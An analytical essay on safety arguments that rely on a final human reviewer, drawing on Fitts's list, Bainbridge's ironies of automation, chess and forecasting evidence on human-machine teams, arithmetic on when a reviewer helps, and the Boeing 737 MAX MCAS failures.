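# Safety arguments that rest on a final human role machines supposedly cannot fill

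## What the argument says and where it can fail

Many automated systems include a final human role, in which a person approves, overrides or answers for what the system does. A doctor signs the report on a scan that software has analyzed, a pilot sits ready to take over from the autopilot, and an official decides a benefits claim that a program has scored. Companies and lawmakers often cite this role as a reason to think the system is safe enough to use. They usually defend the role by naming something machines supposedly lack, such as judgment, empathy or accountability. The researcher Ben Green has found more than forty government policies that require human oversight of algorithms.

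The role has two common forms. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Some writers use the terms differently. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone involved in an individual algorithmic decision as "in" the loop, including many people whom others would place "on" it. They deliberately do not require the person to be effective, because the laws they studied mostly don't require it either.

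Requiring a person's approval can give that person very little control. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model the machine as a program that can pause to query a person, and they classify arrangements by how much the person's answer can affect the result. If a route planner offers a driver only one route, the driver can only reject it, which they call trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, the driver determines the result, but only at the last step. In the third arrangement, the driver and planner pass the problem back and forth from the start. A person decides in all three, so any of them would satisfy a policy that requires only human approval.

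Engineers set out reasoning about such roles in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have written safety cases for decades. AI developers have begun to write them too, and outside evaluators review some of these. In a safety case, the main claim rests on supporting claims, which rest on evidence. A defeater is a doubt or fact that, if true, breaks one of these steps. Suppose the case for a chemical plant includes the claim that an operator will close a valve within ten minutes of an alarm. A maintenance log showing that the night shift mutes the alarm is a defeater.

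### The argument in steps

With C standing for the capacity in question, the argument runs:

1. Safe use of the system requires C.
2. Machines lack C.
3. The person in the final role supplies C.
4. The person will stay in that role for as long as the system is in use.
5. So the system is safe.

The conclusion goes further than the premises. If C is necessary and somebody supplies it, the system meets one requirement for safety but may still fail others. A careful safety case covers the other requirements elsewhere, but policy statements mostly do not.

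Without step 2, the remaining steps support the conclusion about as well as before, since a system in which both the person and the machine had C would hardly be less safe. Step 2 supports step 4 by explaining why the operator should pay for a person at all. When a machine acquires C, the system does not immediately become dangerous, but the reason for keeping the person is gone, and step 4 then rests on habit or law.

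The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* comes close to the full pattern. The association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, adopted it in Porto in October 2025. The statement commits members to "physician-led care" and describes AI as "supporting rather than replacing human judgment, empathy, and accountability". It allows AI to work independently in specific, well-defined tasks, but always under human accountability. In its announcement, *World Physician Leaders Call for Ethical, Physician-Led Integration*, the association listed both patient safety and human oversight among the things that must stay at the core. At the World Health Assembly, it joined other health professions in asking that AI support the relationship between patient and professional, not replace it.

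Here C is judgment, empathy and accountability, "physician-led" covers steps 3 and 4, and the conclusion is patient safety. Nobody states step 2 outright. Doctors who want AI to support rather than replace them may think it would do the job badly. They may also think it should not have the job even if it did it well.

### Capability claims and normative claims

The first of those thoughts is a capability claim, that a person is needed because machines cannot do something well enough. The second is a normative claim, that a person ought to decide, or answer for the decision, however well machines perform. One can tell them apart by asking whether the person should still be there if a machine did better on every measure.

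Better machines can refute a capability claim, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Let *c* be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the false override rate, the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse. The share of wrong results after review is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*,

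and review helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Take an invented reviewer who catches half of all errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs. Behind a machine that errs 20% of the time, this reviewer brings errors down to 11.6%. Behind a machine that errs 2% of the time, the same reviewer pushes them up to almost 3%. The reviewer is as good as before, and the capability claim has become false anyway. (The sum treats all errors as equally bad. A reviewer who catches the few catastrophic ones may be worth a good many spoiled trivial ones.)

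Calculations like this don't bear on normative claims. *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position*, an article from Queen's University in Canada, presents the human role as a moral decision, not a temporary safeguard: "automated systems don't take responsibility. People do." Some legal theorists similarly argue that only someone who could one day stand before a judge should act as one. In practice, people mix normative claims with claims about capability. The engineer Ali Etemad, interviewed for the same article, complains that language models cite papers that do not exist, which is a capability problem that a better model could fix. The neuroradiologist Benjamin Kwan would never replace the human in decisions about whether trainee doctors progress, but partly because the tools may be biased, which is also a capability problem.

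Normative claims can still be weakened indirectly. If having a person in the role leads to more deaths, those who want the person there have to say how many deaths they would accept. Crootof and colleagues note that protecting dignity sometimes has to be balanced against other serious harms. A person with no real control also cannot honestly answer for the result. The bigger problem for a safety case is that a normative claim does not support step 5. A surgeon's duty to answer for an operation, for example, is no evidence that the patient will survive it. A legislature can therefore have good reason to require a person even if that person should not be counted as a safety measure.

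### Fitts's list and the trap behind it

The habit of dividing work by comparing people with machines goes back to a report on air traffic control that the U.S. National Research Council (1951) prepared for the Air Navigation Development Board. Ten psychologists wrote the report, and Paul Fitts edited it. They wanted to know which functions of a future control system should go to people and which to equipment, and they answered with what engineers now call Fitts's list.

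| Humans appeared to surpass machines in | Machines appeared to surpass humans in |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
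| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The psychologists wrote that judgment "appears to be unique in the human". They explained it as selective memory, in which an experienced controller facing a new emergency draws on similar past ones. But they knew that the list's claims about capabilities could become outdated. They were comparing humans with "present-day machines", and they warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do later.

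They also argued against the way people have since used it. They considered automatic control with a human monitor as one possible design, but judged monitoring to be among the worst kinds of work for anyone who has to stay alert. They urged great caution in assuming that people could watch complex machines and take over when the machines broke down. They proposed instead that machines should monitor people and stop them from making dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. This advice is surprising in a document that so many arguments for human oversight rely on, and it appears only a page or two before the list.

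Engineers nicknamed the method MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues call its use in law the MABA-MABA trap. A policymaker worries about a weakness of algorithms, notes that people are strong on that point, and adds a person, expecting the best of both. They accept that people and machines have different strengths, but object that combining them creates a new system with failures that neither has alone, such as botched handovers, misleading displays, and people who approve whatever appears in front of them.

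One example is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain chose to run it in manual mode. This followed the MABA-MABA approach, which lists what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" and assigns tasks accordingly. He did not know that manual mode also removed safeguards and let steering control pass from one helm station to another without the crew realising it. A notice on the screen showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither of two helmsmen saw it. *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) had already explained why such lists generally fail. Automation changes the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so a list of what people and machines each did well beforehand is a poor guide to how they will perform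 together.

### What the person is there to do

Policymakers who insert a person rarely say what the person is for. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine possible roles, which fit fairly well under the doctors' three words.

The corrective roles fall under judgment. A person may fix plain errors, correct for bias, or adjust a sound general answer to an unusual case. For example, a program might estimate the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, while the physician knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. Human review can still leave many errors in place. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system called MIDAS, for a time with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of the fraud findings made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. That is a large improvement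 if the two groups of cases were alike, which they may not have been, but 44% is still a very high error rate for a safeguard. Judgment also covers a resilience role, in which the person takes over or shuts the system down when it breaks, and a friction role, in which the person merely slows it. A rule that demands human approval for each high-speed trade creates a friction role, which almost anyone could fill.

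Arguments from empathy or dignity give the human a dignitary role. Some hold that automating a serious decision treats the person affected as an object, and that a human decision-maker shows respect by being human. A weaker version values the human decision-maker for what they make possible, such as a chance to be heard. The interface role partly fits here, since a physician who delivers an algorithm's bad news adds something even without the power to change the result.

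The third group concerns accountability. Somebody has to bear the blame or the legal liability. Otherwise there may be a responsibility gap, where an automated system causes harm for which no person can fairly be blamed. Somebody may also have to give reasons for the decision (the justificatory role), and those reasons can be an honest account or a story made up afterwards. Crootof and colleagues also describe a stand-in role, in which the person's presence only shows that the authorities have done something, and they suspect that many humans in the loop are there for this reason. A worse case is the moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had real control over it. After the *McCain* collision, the Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the same navigation system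 to its destroyers.

The ninth role, the "warm body", fits none of the three words. It exists to protect the person's job.

Of the nine roles, only the corrective and resilience roles, and sometimes friction, are meant to make the outcome safer. A regulator may have good reasons to want the others, even if they make decisions somewhat less accurate. A safety case goes wrong when it relies on a person to catch errors but the law put that person there to give reasons or take the blame.

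### Claims about what machines will never do

People have long made claims like step 2. A year before Fitts's report, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to a group of them, which he called "arguments from various disabilities". In these arguments, the objector grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but says that nobody will ever make one do X. His examples of X included being kind, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

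Turing answered that people offer no support for these claims and reach them by unconscious induction. They have seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and conclude that machines must be like that. Many of the limits came from the small storage capacity of machines at the time. Turing compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

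Developments since then have mostly supported Turing. In 2019, for example, the legal scholar Harry Surden, quoted by Crootof and colleagues, listed persuasion, open conversation and common sense among the areas where AI worked poorly or not at all. In an international assessment of AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported experiments in which AI-generated content could influence people as effectively as human writing. They also reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Newer systems have since gone well past that.

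The reply shows that the evidence for "never" is bad, but it does not show that machines will fill the role soon, as people sometimes conclude. Turing was careful about this when discussing Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything. He said only that the evidence she had gave her no reason to think it could. A safety case only needs to show that a particular system cannot fill the role during the period the case covers, and tests can support that narrower claim. The mistake is to treat results from one year's models as a fact about all machines and set no date for testing again.

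Turing also noticed that when objectors are shown a method by which a machine could do X, they find the method "really rather base" and say it does not count. Their claim is then no longer about performance. The view that a machine's kindness is not real kindness may be defensible, but anyone who holds it needs a separate argument that the difference matters for safety.

### What automation does to the person

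Even while step 2 holds, automation affects the person in step 3. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how, using examples from process plants and flight decks. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), Hollnagel and Dekker restate it as a solution that increases the problem instead of reducing it.

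In Bainbridge's account, the designer thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible, which leaves them an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Usually these tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

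A plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, but the operator must then check those decisions. The operator cannot follow them in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should override the computer's. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible. That seems right when checking means redoing the work, but too strong when an answer is much easier to check than to find and the checker has time. Much of the disagreement over human oversight is about which of these situations a given reviewer is in.

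Taking over is harder because of deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task after a machine has taken over most of it. An experienced process operator moves a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few small actions. After months of only monitoring, the same operator overshoots and corrects, and the output swings around the target. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they have lost skill just when they need more of it than usual. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would not have. Practice on a simulator helps, but it can't cover faults that nobody has thought of. The last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because they need a person least often.

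Automation bias is a different weakness. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and it affects skilled people too. Etemad's invented references illustrate it. A student shows automation bias if they ask a language model for a source, find nothing in the library catalogue and cite the paper anyway.

### Five ways the argument can fail

1. The person never supplied C. Step 3 was false from the first day, and a measured catch rate would have shown it. The fault need not lie with the person. Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of such arrangements into five groups, and only one of them concerns the human: the others lie in the machine, the workflow, the interface and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They also cite four conditions for effective oversight, namely that the person understands the system, has the self-control to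 act on their own judgment, has the power to intervene, and wants what the oversight is for. A job title guarantees none of these.

2. The person loses C. Step 3 was true once, and then deskilling or growing trust in the machine wore it away. A single test at launch cannot reveal this. Only repeated measurement can, and the catch rate may fall just as the machine's rising reliability makes everyone feel safer.

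3. Machines acquire C. Step 2 becomes false, and with it goes the main reason for step 4. The sign is that the machine alone does as well as the machine with its reviewer, or better. Safety may well improve, but the old safety case no longer explains why.

4. Someone removes the person although machines still lack C. Here steps 1 to 3 were sound and step 4 was not. Reviewers are slow and cost money, and an operator under pressure from competitors can give up the role by degrees, first asking for approval of every action, then of a sample, then of none.

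5. C was not what kept the system safe. Step 1 was wrong. The protection came from something else, perhaps a mechanical interlock, or a machine too weak to do much damage, and the person got the credit. Removing the person would then do no harm, while removing the interlock might cause a disaster that nobody's safety case had foreseen.

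## Chess and forecasting: how long human judgment added to the machine's

Chess has an unusually long record of claims that a task needed something only people had. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, that strong players don't find their moves by counting through alternatives. They first see where on the board something is happening, then calculate only there. Programs, he argued, could only count, and the number of possible continuations grows too fast for counting to get far. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus, a weak amateur, who protested that he had only been describing the programs of 1965. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessing that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, in which case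 it might get bored and want to talk about poetry.

For some years the results supported them. Garry Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls playing thirty-two computers at once in Hamburg in 1985, the year he became world champion, and winning every game. In one he was getting into trouble until he tricked the machine into accepting a sacrifice it should have refused. In 1996 he narrowly beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, and after the match Hofstadter told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought." Kasparov lost the rematch in 1997. He calls Deep Blue intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is. It evaluated some 200 million moves a second, with nothing like the insight Dreyfus described.

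If Hofstadter was right the second time, step 1 of the argument, the claim that the task requires C, was wrong. Machines lacked insight in 1997 and won without it. (They showed insight of a sort in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had taught itself the game, beat the leading program Stockfish while searching about a thousandth as many positions per second.) Anyone who says that a task requires judgment is claiming that there is no other way to do it well, which is much harder to show than that today's machines lack judgment.

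### The years of the human partner

People could still be useful alongside chess computers after losing to them. In 1998 Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov at what he called advanced chess, in which both players could consult a computer during the game. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. In a passage reprinted by the blog Teeming Multitudes (2010), Kasparov writes that the machine had "nullified" his advantage in calculating tactics, and that human creativity mattered even more once nobody had to fear a blunder. Six games are not much evidence for the claim about creativity, but they suggest that a good part of his superiority over Topalov had come from skills a computer could supply.

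The better-known event is a 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the site Playchess, open to any mixture of people and computers. According to the extract in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), the prize money attracted several groups of strong grandmasters, each working with several machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

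Writers on management and AI have repeated that sentence ever since, usually to show that people and machines do best together, but one tournament is weak evidence for that. The result also complicates the case for giving an expert the final role, because the winners knew far less about chess than the grandmasters they beat. The winners did add something to their computers' play in 2005, but their skill lay in getting the computers to look very deeply into the right positions, which is closer to operating the engines well than to chess judgment.

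The advantage of pairing a person with an engine did not last. In 2017, an engine playing alone won a freestyle event on the site Infinity Chess. Engines now play at about 3600 on the Elo rating scale, according to *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026), while the best people are rated a little above 2800. A gap of 800 points means the weaker side can expect about one point from a hundred games, but the comparison is rough because engines and people earn their ratings against different opponents. In a reply to a reader, Friedel relayed one expert's estimate that a world champion with unlimited time might hope for one draw in ten games.

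Those figures describe a person playing alone. A person working with an engine only needs to be right on the rare occasions when the two disagree, and correspondence chess is the best place to look for such occasions. Players have days for each move, and the international federation lets them use engines. Nearly every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. Perhaps the human players no longer add anything, or perhaps they do, but engine play is already so close to perfect that no improvement can turn a draw into a win. The difference doesn't matter for a safety case, because either way the person has no measurable effect on the result.

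The human partner stayed useful for about ten or twenty years after the machine had overtaken the best player. Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* quotes Kasparov's later description of the whole period of competition as "a tiny dot on the historical timeline". Chess itself is flourishing. Tournaments kept the human player by banning the computer, which makes sense because people watch chess to see other people play and nobody's safety depends on the quality of the moves.

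### The formula and the broken leg

Psychologists were comparing expert judgment with mechanical rules long before computers could play decent chess. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared clinicians with simple formulas in predicting outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. In nearly all of them, the formulas did about as well as the clinicians or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies from medicine, psychology and education and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinician in only 6% to 16%, while the rest were close. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a 13% advantage for mechanical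 prediction.

Meehl also gave the best defence of expert judgment. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. A person can recognise such an accident at sight, but no formula can include a variable for every one. The human's role here is purely corrective, and much of the case for human review of algorithms rests on some version of this argument.

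The example works because a broken leg is unusually strong evidence. It is a plain fact with an obvious effect on cinema-going, and it does not depend on the reviewer's general impression of the professor. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker. Dawes, Faust and Meehl, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), concluded that clinicians who may override a formula whenever they like find too many exceptions, and would usually have done better to accept its answer.

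Managers seem to do the same. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied fifteen firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation, and those who did presumably believed they knew something about the applicants that it had missed. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. Some of the exceptions may well have been broken-leg cases, in which the manager was right to overrule the test, but there were too few of them to make up for the rest.

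### Teams compared with their better member

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the largest recent review of the question. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. From these they calculated 370 effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores.

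Teams of people and AI did much better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better at the task, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). A company that tests its reviewers with and without the software makes only the first comparison, and may conclude that the combination is safest. To find out whether the reviewer is a safeguard, it also has to test the software alone.

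The results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone, and this difference matters more than the average. Where people had outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI had outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. This is likely because people who are better at a task can also tell when to trust the machine on it, while people who are worse at it will often reject the machine's answer when it is right.

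Tasks that involved choosing among options showed losses on average. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed a gain, but it was not statistically significant by itself, and only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from such tasks. Giving people the AI's explanations or its confidence, both common remedies for poor oversight, made no reliable difference. The experiments all predate the current generation of models. Better models would outperform people on more tasks, and in the experiments, adding a human made results worse on tasks where the AI was already better.

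### Forecasting as the current test

Forecasting world events seems like a task where human judgment could remain useful, because the questions are new each time, the information is messy, and nobody can look up the answer. However, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found in 2005 that specialists forecasting politics and economics did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group, the "superforecasters", who did much better, and they became the standard for machines to meet.

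People and bots compete in a seasonal Cup on the forecasting website Metaculus. In June 2025 the top bot came 25th. In the next Cup a bot from the company Mantic came eighth of 549, the first to reach the top ten, according to a news report reposted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that a bot from another company, Preseen, came third in spring 2026, and that in September an AI won the Cup for the first time.

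Winning the Cup proves less than it seems to. When Mantic came eighth, Ben Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, pointed out that the contest had only 60 questions and that most of the entrants were amateurs. Many entrants also skip most of the questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in spring 2026, but also 33rd of the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

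A stricter comparison sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score for each season so far. A score of zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the professionals were ahead.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
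| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals are still ahead, but their lead is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so the true gap could be as large as about six points in either direction. The data rule out a lead like the one the professionals held a year earlier, but don't show that the two sides are equal. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

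ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides similar evidence. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI, while ordinary people average 62.8. Perfect foresight would score 100, and answering 50% to every question would score 50. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the institute says becomes less reliable over time.

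In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) revises his view of what human forecasters contribute. A year earlier, he wrote that language models could not compete with the best of them. He still thinks the models' judgment is generally worse, because they lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living. But he now suspects that forecasters often use judgment in place of analysis they don't have time to do. One bot, for example, read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's PDFs to answer a single question. De Neufville has an interest here, since he works with Preseen, which built the bot. Still, his explanation resembles what happened in chess, where extensive calculation made up for missing insight.

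People probably keep an advantage for now in conditional forecasts, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026) distinguishes these from ordinary forecasts in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at them, and the experts Alexander spoke to in November still placed it below top superforecasters. The gap is serious because decision-makers mostly want conditional forecasts. The same experts expected it to close gradually, and the institute is preparing a benchmark to measure it.

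A human reviewer would be little help on questions where people and machines make the same mistake, because the reviewer would approve the machine's worst forecasts. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have both kept underestimating progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one by the end of November.

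Whether errors are shared matters more than who is better, at least when two forecasts can be averaged. Suppose a person and a machine make unrelated errors with no consistent direction, where error means the distance from the best forecast anyone could have made. If they are equally accurate, the simple average of their forecasts has half the squared error of either. The average still beats the machine alone until the person's squared error is three times the machine's. A somewhat worse forecaster can therefore be well worth including, provided the errors really are unrelated. In the final human role, however, the reviewer normally decides whether the machine's answer stands instead of contributing half of it, and so needs to be right about when to overrule the machine.

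### When a reviewer helps

The earlier condition for review to reduce errors also gives a threshold for the machine's error rate, below which a given reviewer does harm. With *p* for that rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false override rate, and with all errors costing the same, the condition is

*pc* > (1 − *p*)*f*.

Multiplying out the right-hand side and moving the term *pf* to the left gives *p*(*c* + *f*) > *f*, or

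*p* > *f* / (*c* + *f*).

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils only 1% of correct outputs would have an excellent record in most of the experiments above. For this reviewer, the threshold is a machine error rate of 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6%. If the machine errs 5% of the time, 10,000 outputs contain 500 errors, and the reviewer corrects 300 and adds 95, which leaves 295. If the machine errs 1% of the time, the reviewer corrects 60 of the 100 errors and adds 99, which leaves 139, so the system would be more accurate without the reviewer.

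When *f* is small the threshold is roughly *f*/*c*, so if the machine becomes ten times more reliable, the reviewer's ratio of false overrides to catches must be ten times lower. In practice that ratio tends to rise. The errors a better machine still makes are likely to be subtle, and people who rarely see an error stop looking hard, so *c* falls. Chess shows how low *f* may need to be. A partner who spoils 1% of an engine's good moves will spoil at least one in about a third of forty-move games, and against a strong opponent one spoiled move may be enough to lose.

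The threshold applies separately to any group of outputs that someone can pick out in advance. If a machine errs 1% of the time overall but 10% of the time on the cases it marks as uncertain, the same reviewer makes the results worse by reviewing every case but improves them by reviewing only the marked ones. The 2005 amateurs did something similar when they chose which positions to examine more deeply. Meehl's broken leg also fits, as a rule for stepping in only on certain kinds of evidence.

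Equal costs are a poor assumption for many safety systems. Suppose an error that gets through costs *k* times as much as a false override. The condition becomes

*p* > *f* / (*kc* + *f*).

With *k* = 100 and the same reviewer, the threshold drops from 1.6% to about 0.017%, or one error in 6,000 outputs. A reviewer who makes the system less accurate can therefore still make it safer. (The reviewer's time costs something as well, which raises the threshold again. And *k* can be less than 1, if stopping a machine that was right is the more dangerous mistake.)

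This is the best argument for keeping a person behind a very good machine, but it depends on the reviewer's catch rate for severe errors, which hardly anyone measures. Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 10,000 outputs, of which 49 do one unit of harm each and one does 1,000. The reviewer from before prevents about 29 units of harm by catching trivial errors and causes about 100 through false overrides, so they must catch more than about 7% of severe errors to do more good than harm. Even that rate may be hard to reach, because a severe error may look like nothing the reviewer has ever seen. Measuring the catch rate by watching the reviewer at work is slow, since it takes some 300,000 outputs to collect thirty severe errors. Planting severe errors among the real outputs is faster, but it measures the catch rate only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

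## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety assessment that counted on the pilots

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show the regulator how likely each fault is and how much harm it could do. These assessments often assume that the pilots will correct a fault. With the Boeing 737 MAX, that assumption failed twice in five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

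### What the software did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the plane's angle to the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor showed too high an angle, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse this with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later.

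The plane had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, the software would keep pushing the nose down needlessly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a gentler MCAS that Boeing had already built for an Air Force tanker. That version used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the control column.

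At first, MCAS on the MAX could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at lower speeds, because test pilots had found the plane handled badly near a stall. A few hours after managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. The committee's staff could not establish whether he knew about the change. The FAA agreed to the removal, and most MAX pilots did not learn that MCAS existed until after the first crash.

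### Four seconds

Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, meaning it could add to the crew's workload or reduce their control of the plane. The two worse ratings are "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the worse the rating, the rarer the fault has to be. On the industry's usual scale, a major fault may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. A catastrophic fault must also never result from the failure of a single part. Because Boeing rated the fault as major, it could keep the single sensor.

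The rating depended on what the pilots would do. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines this. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would easily recognise the fault, counter it with the ordinary controls, and immediately trim away any heavy force on the column. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which is to flip two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim motor and then trim by hand with a wheel.

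Boeing expected pilots to start correcting a fault within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, traced the figure to FAA guidance for test pilots. The guidance told them to wait before correcting a fault, typically one second to recognise it and three to react, so that tests would allow for a normal delay. Manufacturers seem to have treated this instruction to test pilots as a prediction about airline pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The stabiliser would move the full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds.

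The panel found no studies that supported the four-second assumption. The three-second reaction time went back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds and sometimes minutes to respond to malfunctions. NASA researchers found that airline pilots responded more slowly than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the fault. Test pilots are a poor guide to response times because they know which fault is coming and what to do about it.

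In Boeing's own simulator assessment in 2012, one test pilot stopped a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. An engineer asked whether Boeing should adopt the worst rating, "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The MAX's chief project engineer said he had not known about the finding when he approved MCAS. The slow response was a reason to test more pilots, even though one pilot is a tiny sample and the test simulated a tightening turn rather than a climb after take-off.

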